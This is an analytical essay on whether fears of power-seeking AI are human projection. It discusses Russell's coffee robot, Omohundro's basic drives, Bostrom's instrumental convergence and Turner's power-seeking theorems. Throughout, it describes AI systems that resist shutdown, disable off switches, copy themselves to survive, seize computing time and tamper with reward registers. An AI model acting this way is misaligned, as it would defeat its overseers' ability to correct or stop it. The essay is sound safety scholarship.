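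Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) discusses a warning from the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels that AI capable of evolving might be risky long before it reached human-level intelligence. The warning fits the article's own premises rather well, because if the drive to survive comes from selection and not from intelligence, a fairly stupid program could have it.

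### Caring about survival and needing to survive

In a July 2025 lecture, the AI researcher and Nobel Prize winner Geoffrey Hinton described a chatbot that had copied itself to another server when it was about to be replaced, and said that it "really doesn't want to be shut down". The journalist Amanda Gefter disputes his account of the test in her 2026 Quanta Magazine essay, *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* When she asked Hinton whether he thought the model had a survival instinct, he answered that any sufficiently intelligent agent that can create subgoals will realise that it has to survive to achieve the goals people gave it.

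Gefter asked Ezequiel Di Paolo, a cognitive scientist of the enactive school, what it would take for an AI to care about its survival. Villalobos and Ward opposed this school, although it goes back to Maturana's co-author Varela. Di Paolo starts from Maturana and Varela's idea that a living thing produces itself, and in doing so also keeps itself distinct from its surroundings. In 2005 he pointed out that these two activities pull in opposite directions. A cell must be open to the world to take in the matter and energy it needs to produce itself, but it must close itself off to stay distinct. It copes by changing what its membrane lets through as its needs and surroundings change. Some things are therefore good or bad for the cell, whatever an observer says.

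Di Paolo thinks an AI would need a body in this sense to care about surviving. Its parts would have to depend on one another and on exchanges with the outside, and the whole would have to be precarious, though it need not look human. He imagines a robot whose skills fade unless it uses them, and which overheats when it does. Such a robot might ask whether a job could wait until tomorrow. Gefter explains that a language model is very different, because its output does nothing to maintain it and it doesn't fall apart if it produces the wrong words. She concludes that Hinton has this backwards, and that self-preservation can't be a subgoal because it has to be the core goal.

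Di Paolo disagrees with the view that all purposes are observer-relative. Maturana would say that neither the cell nor the chatbot has a purpose, but Di Paolo thinks the cell really has one. He can therefore contrast living things with present machines without explaining away human purposes. Here he is closer to Searle, although he looks for the difference in the organisation of a living body rather than in the causal powers of a brain. He also thinks someone could conceivably build a machine with the right organisation.

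Hinton and Di Paolo may be addressing different questions, however. Di Paolo describes what it takes to care about existing, while Hinton's argument requires only that an agent continue to exist because it has something to do. A robot vacuum cleaner returns to its charger when its battery runs low so that it can keep cleaning the floor, and nobody thinks it cares about existing. Its makers programmed this behaviour, so it didn't reason its way to the charger, but the example shows that a system can maintain itself for the sake of a task without having a precarious body. If resistance to shutdown needs no more than this, Di Paolo has shown at most that a machine resisting shutdown would not care about existing.

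His argument does count against another of Hinton's claims, that these systems "want to survive like we do". So does Hinton's own reasoning, because a survival subgoal should lapse when the task is finished or when shutting down would help the task, while most people still want to live after finishing a task.

### The corporation as a model

The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang has suggested that people based the machine they fear on economic life. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell recounts his argument in Gefter's essay. Chiang asks what sort of entity pursues a single goal no matter what, even if this uses up the world's resources. His answer is a big corporation, whose one goal is to increase value for shareholders. In his words, capitalism "will do whatever it takes to prevent us from turning it off".

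It seems plausible that people who work in technology companies would imagine a superintelligent machine as a company without employees. But if Chiang is right about corporations, they count against the view that only evolved or living things seek power. On his account, a corporation shows instrumental convergence even though it has no testosterone and doesn't metabolise. It gathers resources and resists people who try to stop it because both help raise its share price.

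Corporations are an imperfect example, though, because the people who run them bring their own ambitions to work, and competition removes firms that neglect their survival. A defender of Pinker could therefore say that a corporation's drive for power comes from the evolved ambitions of the people in charge. To find out how much the structure contributes by itself, one would need a corporation without people, which is roughly the AI case already in dispute.

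### Explaining a belief and refuting it

Even if one of these explanations is right, and people fear power-seeking machines because they are primates or because they have seen what companies do, the fear could still be correct. A man who was bitten as a child may distrust every dog he meets, including one that is about to bite him. His childhood is a reason not to treat his distrust as evidence about that dog, but it is not evidence that the dog is safe.

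The origin of a belief matters most when nothing else supports it. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who wrote one of the leading versions of the argument that AI will seek power, thinks the claim has independent support. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), he complains that some versions of the evolutionary objection neglect the argument they are supposed to answer. That argument's premise is that "power is useful for pursuing objectives", so a machine with a problematic objective has an incentive to seek power by default. The argument doesn't infer that AIs will seek power from the fact that humans do, and the truth of its premise doesn't depend on the motives of the people who thought of it.

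Pinker does consider a danger of this kind, an AI so good at one of its goals, such as commandeering energy, that it violates others, such as human safety. He answers that engineers will have plenty of time to add safeguards, because progress in AI is "hype-defyingly slow". Progress since 2015 has been much faster than he forecast. He then asks whether the machine would disable the safeguards, and replies, "Why would it want to?" Carlsmith would answer that the safeguards stand between the machine and its objective. Pinker takes the worry to assume a wish to depose one's masters, but the machine would only need to treat the safeguards as another obstacle.

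The critics' objections are also hard to reconcile. Pinker thinks the feared machine is too much like a certain kind of man, while Mitchell objects that it behaves like no human being, since a person sent for coffee doesn't try to accumulate all the world's resources first. Both could be right about different stories, but reading human traits into machines doesn't fully explain a story about a machine that behaves unlike any human.

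None of this proves that Carlsmith's premise supports his conclusion. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) challenges the appeal to instrumental convergence, which is a better way to attack the argument than explaining psychologically why people find it convincing. In 2019, LeCun and Zador debated the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio online, and TurnTrout complains in *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence* that none of them saw what they should have been debating. They should have asked how probable it is that seeking power is the best policy for a machine in a given environment, or that a machine will learn to seek it, and facts about primates can't settle either question.

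### The opposite mistake

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, also reject anthropomorphism. In *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they give the example of someone who predicts that AIs will take revenge on humanity for unpaid work. They reject this prediction because a machine can be highly intelligent without any of the mechanisms that make humans vengeful.

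Yudkowsky and Soares call the opposite mistake mechanomorphism, the assumption that an AI must behave like a stereotypical machine. (Freire and colleagues use the word for treating things that aren't machines as if they were.) Yudkowsky and Soares think a sufficiently capable AI would know exactly what its operators meant, and they worry that it wouldn't care. So here too they criticise an argument for their own side, the prediction that an AI will blindly carry on with its task until everyone is dead, without ever knowing that people wanted something else, rather like Wiener's bottle factory.

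Yudkowsky and Soares's main example is Garry Kasparov, who said in 1989 that no machine would ever beat him, because a machine would always remain a tool. In 1996 an early version of Deep Blue sacrificed a pawn against him in a way that he called "a wonderful and extremely human move", and in 1997 he lost a match to its successor. A human player who lost all desire to win would play badly, but Deep Blue played very well without that desire, because it found its moves by searching enormous numbers of positions. Yudkowsky and Soares think Kasparov was anthropomorphizing when he assumed that chess of that quality had to come from something like a human mind, and so that a machine without one would play like a person with something missing.

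This is a good reply to anyone who argues that a machine can't do what human drives make people do because it lacks those drives. It applies to Levine's comparison between a computer and a table, and to Gefter if she infers that a machine would not resist shutdown because it lacks a living body. It works less well against Boudry, who says only that a machine without a survival instinct may have no lasting goal for survival to serve, not that it must be feeble or rigid. Deep Blue even supports his point, since it was tenacious only at chess.

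### The parts of the objection that survive

The objection still has force against predictions that depend on a human motive, and Boudry collects several. The writer Noah Smith hopes that AIs, having subjugated us, will let us live as "well-cared-for pets", but keeping pets makes sense only for an owner who enjoys them. The historian Yuval Noah Harari expects AI to become the alpha predator. Boudry also includes Russell's "gorilla problem", which says we would be at the mercy of a much smarter agent as gorillas are at ours, but this one seems to survive his criticism. Much of the harm people do to gorillas comes from clearing forest for farms and mines, and hardly anyone clears forest in order to rule over gorillas. The comparison requires a difference in ability and a conflict over land, but neither side has to want power.

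The objection also shows that people's impressions, a common kind of evidence about AI goals, are weak evidence. A chatbot that pleads for its life will strike many people as wanting to live, but given Heider and Simmel's findings, that impression deserves little trust. A confident impression that a chatbot wants nothing is also unreliable, as the example of the user who never noticed Day's goals suggests.

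The version of this objection that Carlsmith takes most seriously is that no one was trying to prevent power-seeking when humans evolved, whereas AI developers could try. It may not be very hard to train capable systems that don't seek power in unintended ways, across a wide enough range of situations. He notes that some training methods resemble evolution, such as the league of competing players used to train AlphaStar, a program that plays *StarCraft II*, so the contrast is not always sharp. Anyone who defends this version no longer claims that the danger is only human projection, and is instead relying on engineers being able to train it away.

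## The reply that effects do not depend on how a machine is described

People who fear power-seeking machines can answer the projection objection without claiming that machines have minds. They point out that a machine does the same damage whether or not anyone describes it as wanting something. They differ in how much wanting they still attribute to machines, and several attribute more than their argument requires.

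### From motives to behaviour

In his review, Searle wrote that people who set out to build an artificial brain must get the inner mental processes right, and that if they don't, "the behavior that results is irrelevant". Hibbard, in a comment on the review, thinks Searle has this backwards, because the danger of AI is in its behaviour and consciousness has no bearing on that. He mentions self-driving cars, which Google worked hard to make safe, and expects much greater danger from computers that run the entire world economy and keep every human company.

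Searle's sentence is about how to duplicate a mind, and behaviour may well be irrelevant to whether somebody has done that. Hibbard is asking what could hurt people. Both could be right, in which case Searle's sentence is no reason to worry less about the danger.

The car example is a limited reply to Searle, because he never denied that machines cause accidents. A car with failed brakes doesn't chase a person who jumps aside, or stop a mechanic from fixing the brakes. People who fear power-seeking expect machines to do things like these. Hibbard describes something closer to their fear, which he calls "wireheading", in which a computer deludes itself about its observations or alters the source of the approval it receives, for example by modifying the people who give it. A computer could do either without malice, but it would take more than a mechanical fault like brake failure.

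In *The Top Myths About Advanced AI*, the Future of Life Institute, which works on risks from advanced AI, uses the example of a heat-seeking missile to answer people who think machines can't have goals. It says that machines can have goals "in the narrow sense of exhibiting goal-oriented behavior", because the most economical explanation of the missile's flight is that it has the goal of hitting its target. It adds that the claim that machines can't have goals would not reassure anyone being chased by such a missile.

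This account of goals is close to Dennett's. How economical an explanation is depends partly on who needs it. But the pilot is frightened because the missile turns when the aeroplane turns, and that happens however anyone explains it. A pilot who agreed with Maturana and Varela that nothing has purposes would have just as much reason to eject.

The missile is still a poor model of a machine that seeks power. People built it to hit aircraft and fired it, so Searle can class it with the robots that a conscious person programs to kill. It also acquires no resources, and it destroys itself when it succeeds. The institute also compares AI to people who build a hydroelectric dam and flood an anthill without hating ants. This is closer to what people fear from AI, but neither example explains why a machine given one task would start doing something else, such as acquiring computers or disabling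 its off switch.

### The coffee robot and the chess robot

Russell's explanation is that a robot can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. He put the idea in mathematical form in his 2019 exchange with LeCun and Zador, which *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces. He described a Markov decision process, a model that lists the possible states of the world, the actions available in each, the probability that an action leads to each next state, and the rewards. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that maximizes the expected total reward.

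In Russell's model, the robot is rewarded only for fetching the coffee. A human might switch the robot off, and the robot can press a button that switches off the human. Suppose the reward is 1, the human has a 1% chance of stopping the robot on its way, and pressing the button carries no penalty. The robot's expected reward is 0.99 if it ignores the human and 1 if it presses the button first. The optimal policy therefore includes pressing the button, even if the chance of interruption is only one in a million.

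Russell stresses that the model contains no hatred, no desire for power and no survival instinct, "nothing except the desire to fetch the coffee successfully". The calculation doesn't require even that desire, because it uses only the number 1 assigned to the coffee's arrival, so someone who hates coffee could solve the problem by hand and get the same answer.

Russell's wording makes the argument look more psychological than it is. His lecture slides give the reasoning in the first person: "I must fetch the coffee", I can't do so if I'm dead, and therefore "I must disable my off-switch". An article in Scientific American similarly refers to the machine's "wish to preserve its own existence", though it explains that this wish is neither innate nor put there by people. Readers who know that people attribute motives to moving triangles may understandably distrust this argument for the same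 reason.

Most of LeCun and Zador's reply concerned whether anyone would build such a robot and whether attacking people would be its best policy. LeCun also argued that instrumental subgoals are much weaker drives than hardwired objectives, and asked how else to explain why orangutans, which are not social, don't try to dominate. That may be right about orangutans, but Russell's model has no separate drive to press the button that could be weak or strong, because the policy takes the larger of two numbers. LeCun could answer that real machines will be more like orangutans than like the model, which would be an objection about how those machines work.

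The computer scientist Steve Omohundro had made a broader version of the argument a decade earlier in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He claimed that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have drives to improve themselves, protect themselves and acquire resources. He called them drives because they are "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted", a definition that does not mention feelings. In a talk on the paper, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he warned that a carelessly designed chess robot would resist anyone who tried to unplug it, break into other machines to copy itself, and "behave like a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess".

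Omohundro defines an intelligent system as one that attempts to accomplish some goal by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it, whether it is built from neural networks or theorem provers. Someone who thinks that machines have no goals can reply that no machine fits this definition. The same reply works against his later paper. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) reduces the argument to the point that you can't play chess while you are switched off, so if you aim to play it well, you should try to stay switched on. This is right, but it starts from a goal, and it concludes with what you should do, not with what a machine will do.

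In the talk, Omohundro also appeals to a theorem from economics, according to which others can exploit an agent unless it acts as if it maximises expected utility, where utility is a number that ranks outcomes. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, wasting time and fuel without ever improving her position. The phrase "as if" seems to suit the reply, since it describes a pattern of choices and doesn't require a wish behind them. But Omohundro again assumes values, because he counts a system as exploited only if it loses resources without compensating benefit "according to its own values".

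A better example of his is a chess robot, which presumably has a register, a small piece of memory that counts the games it has won. If its designers set it to make the number in the register as large as possible, it can increase the number without playing chess. Changing the register doesn't help a robot set to promote actual wins. Until they have a chance to change the register, both robots may play the same moves, and an observer could say of either that it wants to win at chess. The robots differ in what their machinery evaluates. An observer who relied on the description alone would be wrong about the first robot, which would alter its register however it was described.

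### Bostrom's instrumental reasons

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, first warns against anthropomorphism, as when people say that their car didn't want to start. He also borrows an example from Yudkowsky, old science-fiction magazine covers that showed a monstrous alien carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artist had presumably never asked why a giant bug would find a woman attractive. Bostrom thinks an artificial mind could be far less like us than such an alien, because evolution would at least have given the alien motives to do with food, injury and offspring. An AI's only final goal might be to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

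Bostrom accepts much of Pinker's complaint before making his own case. By "intelligence" he means skill at prediction, planning and working out how to achieve goals. He allows that a very intelligent system might contain nothing that works like human beliefs and desires, and suggests "optimization process" as a more neutral name for it. He also criticises Omohundro's word "drive", because it suggests a felt pull that willpower can sometimes resist. Filing a tax return helps people achieve most of their other aims by keeping them out of trouble, but people don't have a drive to do it.

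His thesis of instrumental convergence has two parts. The first is that certain things, such as better technology or more resources, would make success more likely for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. The second is that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue these things. The first part is mostly about the world. A second computer makes it easier to calculate a trillion digits of pi, whether or not anyone is trying to do so. The second part requires a machine whose behaviour responds to such facts.

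Bostrom's argument therefore doesn't require consciousness, a survival instinct or even humanlike desires, but it does require something that functions as a final goal. He suggests that motivations may have to be functionally integrated with an agent's decision processes before the agent can be said to have them. A label on the machine or a description in its manual would not meet that condition.

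His strangest example shows how little else he needs to assume. An agent whose final goal is to make 32 paperclips makes them. It can then use extra resources to check that there are 32 and that each meets the specification, and then check again. Each check adds less than the one before, but the agent goes on checking and acquiring resources for further checks as long as no other action has a higher expected utility. People would not normally call this ambition, and the example leaves open whether anybody would build such an agent.

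### The argument without "want", "goal" or "try"

If goal words do no essential work in the reply, it should be possible to remove them. For the acquisition of computing time, the argument then goes like this:

(a) A process has a list of possible outputs. It predicts the result of each, scores each predicted result, and emits the output with the highest score.

(b) Under many different scoring rules, a result scores higher if the process has had more computing time.

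(c) Some outputs on the list obtain computing time, the extra time raises the score by more than obtaining it lowers the score, and the predictions include both effects.

(d) So under many different scoring rules, the process emits outputs that obtain computing time.

Suppose a program scores results by the number of photographs it has labelled by Friday. It labels 1,000 per processor hour and has 100 processor hours. One possible output starts the labelling at once, with a predicted score of 100,000. Another uses an hour to send a message to the computer that allots processor time, which then allots 400 more hours. That leaves 499 hours for labelling, with a predicted score of 499,000, so the program sends the message. It would also do so if the score counted weather simulations or chess positions. If the score fell with every unit of electricity used, the program probably wouldn't send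 the message, which is why (b) refers to many scoring rules, not all.

Condition (c) also requires that the program's predictions cover what happens to the program itself. This restates an assumption in the Alignment Forum's entry on Russell's slogan, *You can't get the coffee if you're dead*, that an agent has enough "big-picture awareness" to connect its own shutdown with the missing coffee.

In this argument, "predicts" means only "produces a number that usually matches what happens later", which a machine for computing tide tables also does. This is the reply to an objector who says that "predicts" and "scores" are psychological words too. Searle would add that people assign the numbers to the machine's voltages. We can also describe the machine without numbers, by saying that some patterns of voltage are followed by a signal on the network cable and others are not. The machine sends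 the signal whichever description we use.

A machine can be dangerous however it is described, but an observer needs the numbers to foresee the danger. Nobody could tell from the voltages alone that a photograph labeller and a weather simulator have anything in common. The generalisation in (b), which makes the argument interesting, depends on grouping machines by what they score.

The restated argument contradicts the second premise of the projection objection, that a machine is dangerous in the feared way only if it really has the purpose of gaining power. It does not contradict the first premise. Even if purposes existed only in descriptions, as Maturana and Varela thought, (a) to (d) would be unaffected. It also does not matter that natural selection never shaped the machine, since the argument from instrumental convergence does not rely on natural selection, as Boudry acknowledges in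 Human Progress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren't*.

Some defenders also attack the first premise, which is a separate reply. The Future of Life Institute does so when it says that machines obviously have goals in a narrow sense. So does Crawford (2023), a writer on technological progress, in an essay on power-seeking AI. He counts a system as goal-seeking if it can "invoke actions towards target world-states", which includes a thermostat. Searle would reply that these are not goals in his sense. Crawford's answer to the complaint that AI has no will of its own is stronger. Bridges have no will either, and they sometimes collapse although people designed them to stand. This reply concedes that AI has no will and disputes only what the objector infers from that. Crawford defends the power-seeking argument against bad objections, but he concludes that power-seeking AI was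 still only a thought experiment in 2023.

Another objection accepts the first premise but tries to draw a practical conclusion from it. *The Fantasies Around Basic AI Drives* (Responsible Intelligent Systems, 2018) argues that a chess program's goals have meaning only relative to the search space in which people defined them, the set of options the program searches. It would then be impossible "by definition" for the program to pursue its goal through strategies in the outside world.

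There is a good point here, which (c) already includes: if every output on the list is a chess move, no output obtains computing time. But this is true because of how people built the program, not because of how its goal is defined. If the list also contained commands to other computers, and the program could predict the effects of those commands on its games, it could calculate a score for them. It could do so even if a philosopher showed that the score had no meaning outside chess. The essay goes on to raise the question of algorithms with a wider search space, which is what the dispute should be about.

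### Money, processor hours and copied files

The objector can reply that even if a machine's outputs obtain something, calling that thing a "resource", or calling its possession "power", still seems to depend on an observer. Uranium ore, for example, was of little use to a medieval miner. On Searle's view, a chip is computing only because somebody interprets its states. So "the machine gathers resources" might be as much a projection as "the machine wants resources".

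Searle's own example of an observer-relative thing, money, counts against the claim that such things have no real effects. A faulty payment program might send £2 million from a hospital's account to a company that rents out computers, leaving the hospital unable to pay its nurses. The program has no concept of money, but the transfer only requires the bank, the hospital and the company to recognise the money.

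Searle could point out that money has its effects through conscious people, but they accept it from a program much as they accept it from a person. His point is more useful as practical advice, because power that depends on people's recognition lasts only while they keep recognising it. If the bank notices the transfer in time and reverses it, the company isn't paid and the program gets no computers, although nobody has touched the program. An administrator's password also depends partly on recognition, since staff can revoke it if they still control the system that checks passwords.

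The use of processor hours depends less on people recognizing it. "Hour" is a human unit and "processor" is a human word, but a chip that runs for 400 hours draws current the whole time, and an electricity meter records this whether or not anyone calls it computing. Other people's programs on the same chip run more slowly or not at all.

Copied files are an even clearer example. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) predicts that systems will copy themselves and disperse the copies, so that the loss of one matters less. One can describe the same events without saying that the systems protect themselves. At noon, a disk in one building holds a certain magnetic pattern, and the computer attached to it sends certain signals. By one o'clock, disks in five buildings hold the pattern and five computers send the signals. At two, somebody cuts the power to the first building,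 and the other four computers keep sending the signals. People decide how similar two patterns must be to count as copies, but their decision doesn't affect whether the signals continue.

The word "power" still raises a difficulty, because power depends on what is useful, and usefulness is relative to something. Bostrom makes a similar point about resources, whose value depends on what they can be used for and therefore on the available technology. But being relative to a technology is different from being relative to an observer's opinion. Floridi's example of food works the same way. Petrol is fuel for a petrol engine but not for a steam engine, regardless of what anyone thinks.

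### Agency and frames of reference

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) defend a position that resembles the first premise of the projection objection. They write from inside the field, since all but one of them work at Google DeepMind and their subject is reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. They define agency roughly as a system's capacity to steer outcomes towards a goal, and they claim that measuring it requires first choosing a reference frame, a set of commitments about what to count. They do not use this to argue that AI is safe.

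Abel and colleagues take agency to involve four properties, largely following a 2009 account by Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde. They argue that agency is relative because each property depends on a choice, although Di Paolo himself thinks a cell really has purposes.

An agent must first have individuality, meaning a boundary between itself and its surroundings. A stick that a man uses to feel his way could count as part of him or as part of the world. Similarly, one could draw the boundary of a learning program around its whole neural network or only the last few layers, and the choice can change which policy counts as optimal.

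An agent must also be the source of its own actions. A bird flapping its wings seems to be the source of its movement, but a wall knocked down by a wrecking ball is not. Researchers can test for this with a causal model, which represents how changes in some variables affect others. The result depends on which variables they include, so the same system may count as an agent in one model but not in another.

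The property that matters most for the projection objection is normativity, or having goals or norms. Abel and colleagues point out that one can describe any system with outputs as if it had a goal. One could say that a broken thermostat that always gives the setting 20 degrees has the goal of setting the temperature to 20 degrees, and that a rock has the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. A mathematical version of this problem arises when one tries to work out a system's rewards from its behaviour. A reward of zero for everything always fits the behaviour, since every action is then equally good. Some further principle, such as a preference for simple explanations or Dennett's test of usefulness, has to rule out the silly goals.

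Adaptivity is the influence of a system's inputs on its outputs. A robot with a fixed rule to turn left at red walls and right at blue ones looks adaptive if any change in output counts, but not once one notices that the rule itself never changes.

Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical. They have no formal proof or exact definition of a reference frame, though they think both are within reach. When they discuss goals, they also seem to conclude rather quickly that the choice of principle is arbitrary because someone has to make it. Doctors have to choose what temperature counts as a fever, but some thresholds are clearly worse than others.

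Suppose they are right anyway. Their term "reference frame" recalls physics, where velocity depends on the frame. Imagine a trolley rolling along a track at 3 metres per second towards a second trolley standing 30 metres ahead. A person on the platform says that the first trolley is moving and the second is at rest. A passenger on the first trolley can say that she is at rest and the second trolley is approaching at 3 metres per second. Both are right, and both expect a collision in ten seconds, so the passenger has good reason to get off whichever description she uses.

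The same goes for the copied files. Someone may choose a frame in which the program is an agent, only the program and its users together are an agent, or there is no agent at all. The four computers go on sending signals in every case. A property can therefore depend on the frame even when the effects do not, so the first premise of the projection objection, even if true, would not prevent those effects.

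The comparison with velocity fails in one respect that favours the objector. Physics has an exact rule for converting a velocity from one frame to another, so everyone can predict the collision from any frame. Abel and colleagues have no such rule for agency, and some frames may be much better than others for predicting what a machine will do. Someone who describes a program as aiming to convince everyone that it is a program will not foresee that it copies itself. Once the copies have been made, they exist however the program is described, but predicting them beforehand depends on choosing a good description. People who choose one that exaggerates the machine's persistence or foresight will expect copies that never appear, so the projection objection can still be right about a particular prediction of this sort.

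The comparison also fails for some of the effects themselves. Whether two trolleys collide hardly depends on the frame chosen, but whether a machine resisted shutdown can depend on where one draws the machine's boundary. Suppose a manager orders the shutdown of a trading program at noon, and the operator, who earns a bonus from it, ignores the order. Everyone can agree that the program is still running at one o'clock. If one draws the boundary around the program alone, it did nothing to resist. If one draws it around the program and the operator together, the combined system resisted successfully, and someone who read only the trading records could not tell which part was responsible.

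## What a machine must do for power-seeking effects to follow

The photograph labeller obtained more computers without anybody saying that it wanted them. But that result depends on the assumption that the labeller emits the output with the highest predicted score. A machine that selected its outputs differently might never send the message that brings the extra computers. The feared effects don't depend on what we call the machine, but they follow only if it works in certain ways, so it is misleading to say that they follow whatever the description.

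### One choice and four final states

Suppose a machine chooses once between shutting down and continuing. If it shuts down, it ends in one final state, with the power off. If it continues, it can reach any one of three other final states, by finishing a map, solving a puzzle or filling a warehouse. Each final state has a score. We don't know the scores, so we draw each one independently from the same continuous distribution, which means ties have probability zero.

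Suppose a machine heads for the final state with the highest score. Each of the four final states is equally likely to score highest, so the machine shuts down with probability 1/4 and continues with probability 3/4. If continuing led to n final states, the probability of continuing would be n/(n + 1), which is 9/10 for nine states and 99/100 for ninety-nine. The shape of the score distribution doesn't affect these probabilities. Shutdown also carries no penalty in this calculation, since it is as likely as the finished map to get the top score.

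Now keep the same four states and change how the machine selects, or how it gets its scores.

| How the machine selects | Probability that it continues |
|---|---|
| It heads for the final state with the highest score | 3/4 |
| It heads for the final state with the lowest score | 3/4 |
| It picks a final state at random and goes there | 3/4 |
| It picks its first move at random | 1/2 |
| It copies a record in which machines always accepted shutdown | 0 |
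| It heads for the highest score, but its designers have fixed the scores so that shutdown wins | 0 |

The machine that heads for the lowest score avoids shutdown three times out of four, just as often as the one that heads for the highest, because the lowest score is also equally likely to fall on any of the four states. It would be odd to say that this machine gets what it wants, so the argument here doesn't need the word "want".

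The two random machines differ because only one of them chooses among final states. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) compares this to the difference between driving to a randomly chosen destination and turning the steering wheel at random. Extra final states make continuing more likely only for a machine that chooses its actions according to the final states they lead to.

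The scores and the number of final states don't affect the machine that copies a record. If the machines in the record had resisted shutdown 30% of the time, a faithful copier would too, and adding a million final states would not change that. This case is relevant to language models because their basic training teaches them to continue text people have written. However, developers then train them further on results.

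If designers fix a machine's scores so that shutdown ranks highest, the machine still pursues the highest-scoring outcome, but that outcome is shutdown. So the argument for power-seeking needs assumptions about both where the scores come from and how the machine uses them. The reply from consequences still depends on these assumptions even if it avoids the word "want".

### The theorem on optimal policies

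The example is a small case of a more general result. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) ask whether the fear of power-seeking machines rests on more than anthropomorphism. They cite Pinker, Mitchell, and LeCun and Zador as suspecting that it doesn't. Their model is a Markov decision process, like the one Russell used for his coffee robot, with a finite number of states. They fix how actions lead from one state to another, vary the rewards, and ask what the optimal policies have in common.

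They define the power of a state as the agent's average ability to collect reward from there, over many possible reward functions:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × the average of [V\*(s) − R(s)]

Here V\*(s) is the largest expected total reward that any policy can achieve starting from state s, and R(s) is the reward for being in s. The definition subtracts R(s) because the agent can't control where it starts. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight later rewards get, and the fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a dead end has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. A state from which the agent can either stay put or move to one other state and stay there has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws.

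There are infinitely many reward functions, so "most" needs a definition in the claim that most of them favour something. Turner and his co-authors take one reward function and rearrange its rewards among the states in every possible way. Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with the video game *Pac-Man*, where a player can die at once by running into a ghost, or survive and reach a cherry or an apple. Scores of 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these three outcomes in six ways. Death gets the top score in two of them, and a fruit gets it in the other four.

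The proof takes every order in which death has the top score and swaps that score with the cherry's. Each swap gives an order in which survival is best. Two different orders never turn into the same one, so at least as many orders favour survival as favour death.

The main theorem, in the version published in 2021, extends this to sets of long-run outcomes for agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future. Suppose relabelling some states would turn one set of outcomes into part of a larger set, and suppose these outcomes share no states with the other outcomes worth choosing. Then, among the rearrangements of any reward function, at least as many favour the larger set as favour the smaller one. So these agents tend not to end up in any given state where they could stay for ever, if there are other such states. Models often represent shutdown as a state that the agent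 can't leave, and in those models the agents tend to avoid it.

The theorem contains no primate psychology, so it is a good answer to anyone who thinks only such a psychology could produce the prediction. But the result is less specific to shutdown than it sounds. Turner and colleagues point out that it also implies a robot will tend not to idle forever at one particular spot in a room, and nobody would call that fear of the spot. The only difference is that the robot can pass through the spot on its way elsewhere but can't leave shutdown.

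Turner and colleagues acknowledge most of the theorem's other limits. It covers optimal policies in finite models where the agent observes the whole state, while trained systems are rarely optimal and rarely see everything. It describes where agents end up but not how they get there. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents will accumulate resources at the expense of others, and they had no formal account of when seeking power disempowers anyone else. They also note that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, so some rearrangements are more likely than others.

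A short time horizon can remove the effect. If γ is 0, the agent considers only the reward for the next state. In the worked example, it would compare the shutdown state with the single state it enters if it continues, and would continue with probability 1/2 no matter how many final states it could reach later.

Turner and Tadepalli later showed that optimality isn't necessary. Their result depends instead on whether the procedure is retargetable, which means roughly that whenever its settings lead to one kind of outcome, rearranging them leads to another. One of their examples is a rule that takes a number from 1 to 6 and chooses death only if the number is 1. This rule isn't intelligent, but it chooses survival for five of the six settings. A rule that always chooses death is not retargetable, and neither is the machine that copies a record of accepted shutdowns.

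They also consider *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which a player explores the rooms of a temple. A learning algorithm called DQN never got out of the first room, so no change to the rewards could make it favour the other rooms. Algorithms that explore better can find those rooms, and a suitable reward can then send them there. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better algorithms are generally more retargetable. They thought that the agents of 2022 were safe in this respect because they couldn't learn the complicated actions needed to resist their designers, but this reason stops applying as agents improve.

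This is still far from a prediction about a particular trained system. Turner and Tadepalli explain in a footnote that rewards change a network during training, but this doesn't guarantee that the network will pursue reward in new situations. The scores in the worked example represent whatever criteria the machine actually uses to choose, which may differ from anything its designers wrote down.

### Counting plans and selecting one

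Some people who fear power-seeking try to avoid assumptions about the machine by arguing that the danger comes from the task. If someone asks for something very difficult, such as a vaccine factory on every continent within a month, most plans that would work may involve seizing things or deceiving people. The danger would then seem to come from the plans, whatever kind of machine carries them out.

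A plan has no effect until something selects it. Suppose the best dangerous plan has a 90% chance of success and the best safe plan has an 80% chance. A machine that picks the plan most likely to succeed will pick the dangerous one. A machine that reliably discards dangerous plans first will pick the safe one, with a chance of success ten percentage points lower. The world determines the size of that gap, but whether the machine accepts the lower chance depends on how it selects plans. The danger would lie purely in the task only if no safe plan could succeed, and then the sensible choice would be not to attempt the task.

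A count of plans can still be informative. If a woman shuffles a pack of cards thoroughly, we can be confident that they won't come out in order, whatever her technique, because almost every arrangement is disordered. But if she sorts the pack, it comes out in order, even though ordered arrangements are just as rare. So the proportion of dangerous plans is good evidence only if developing a machine is more like shuffling than sorting. Much of the criticism of the power-seeking theorems is about whether it is.

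### Useful to have and rational to pursue

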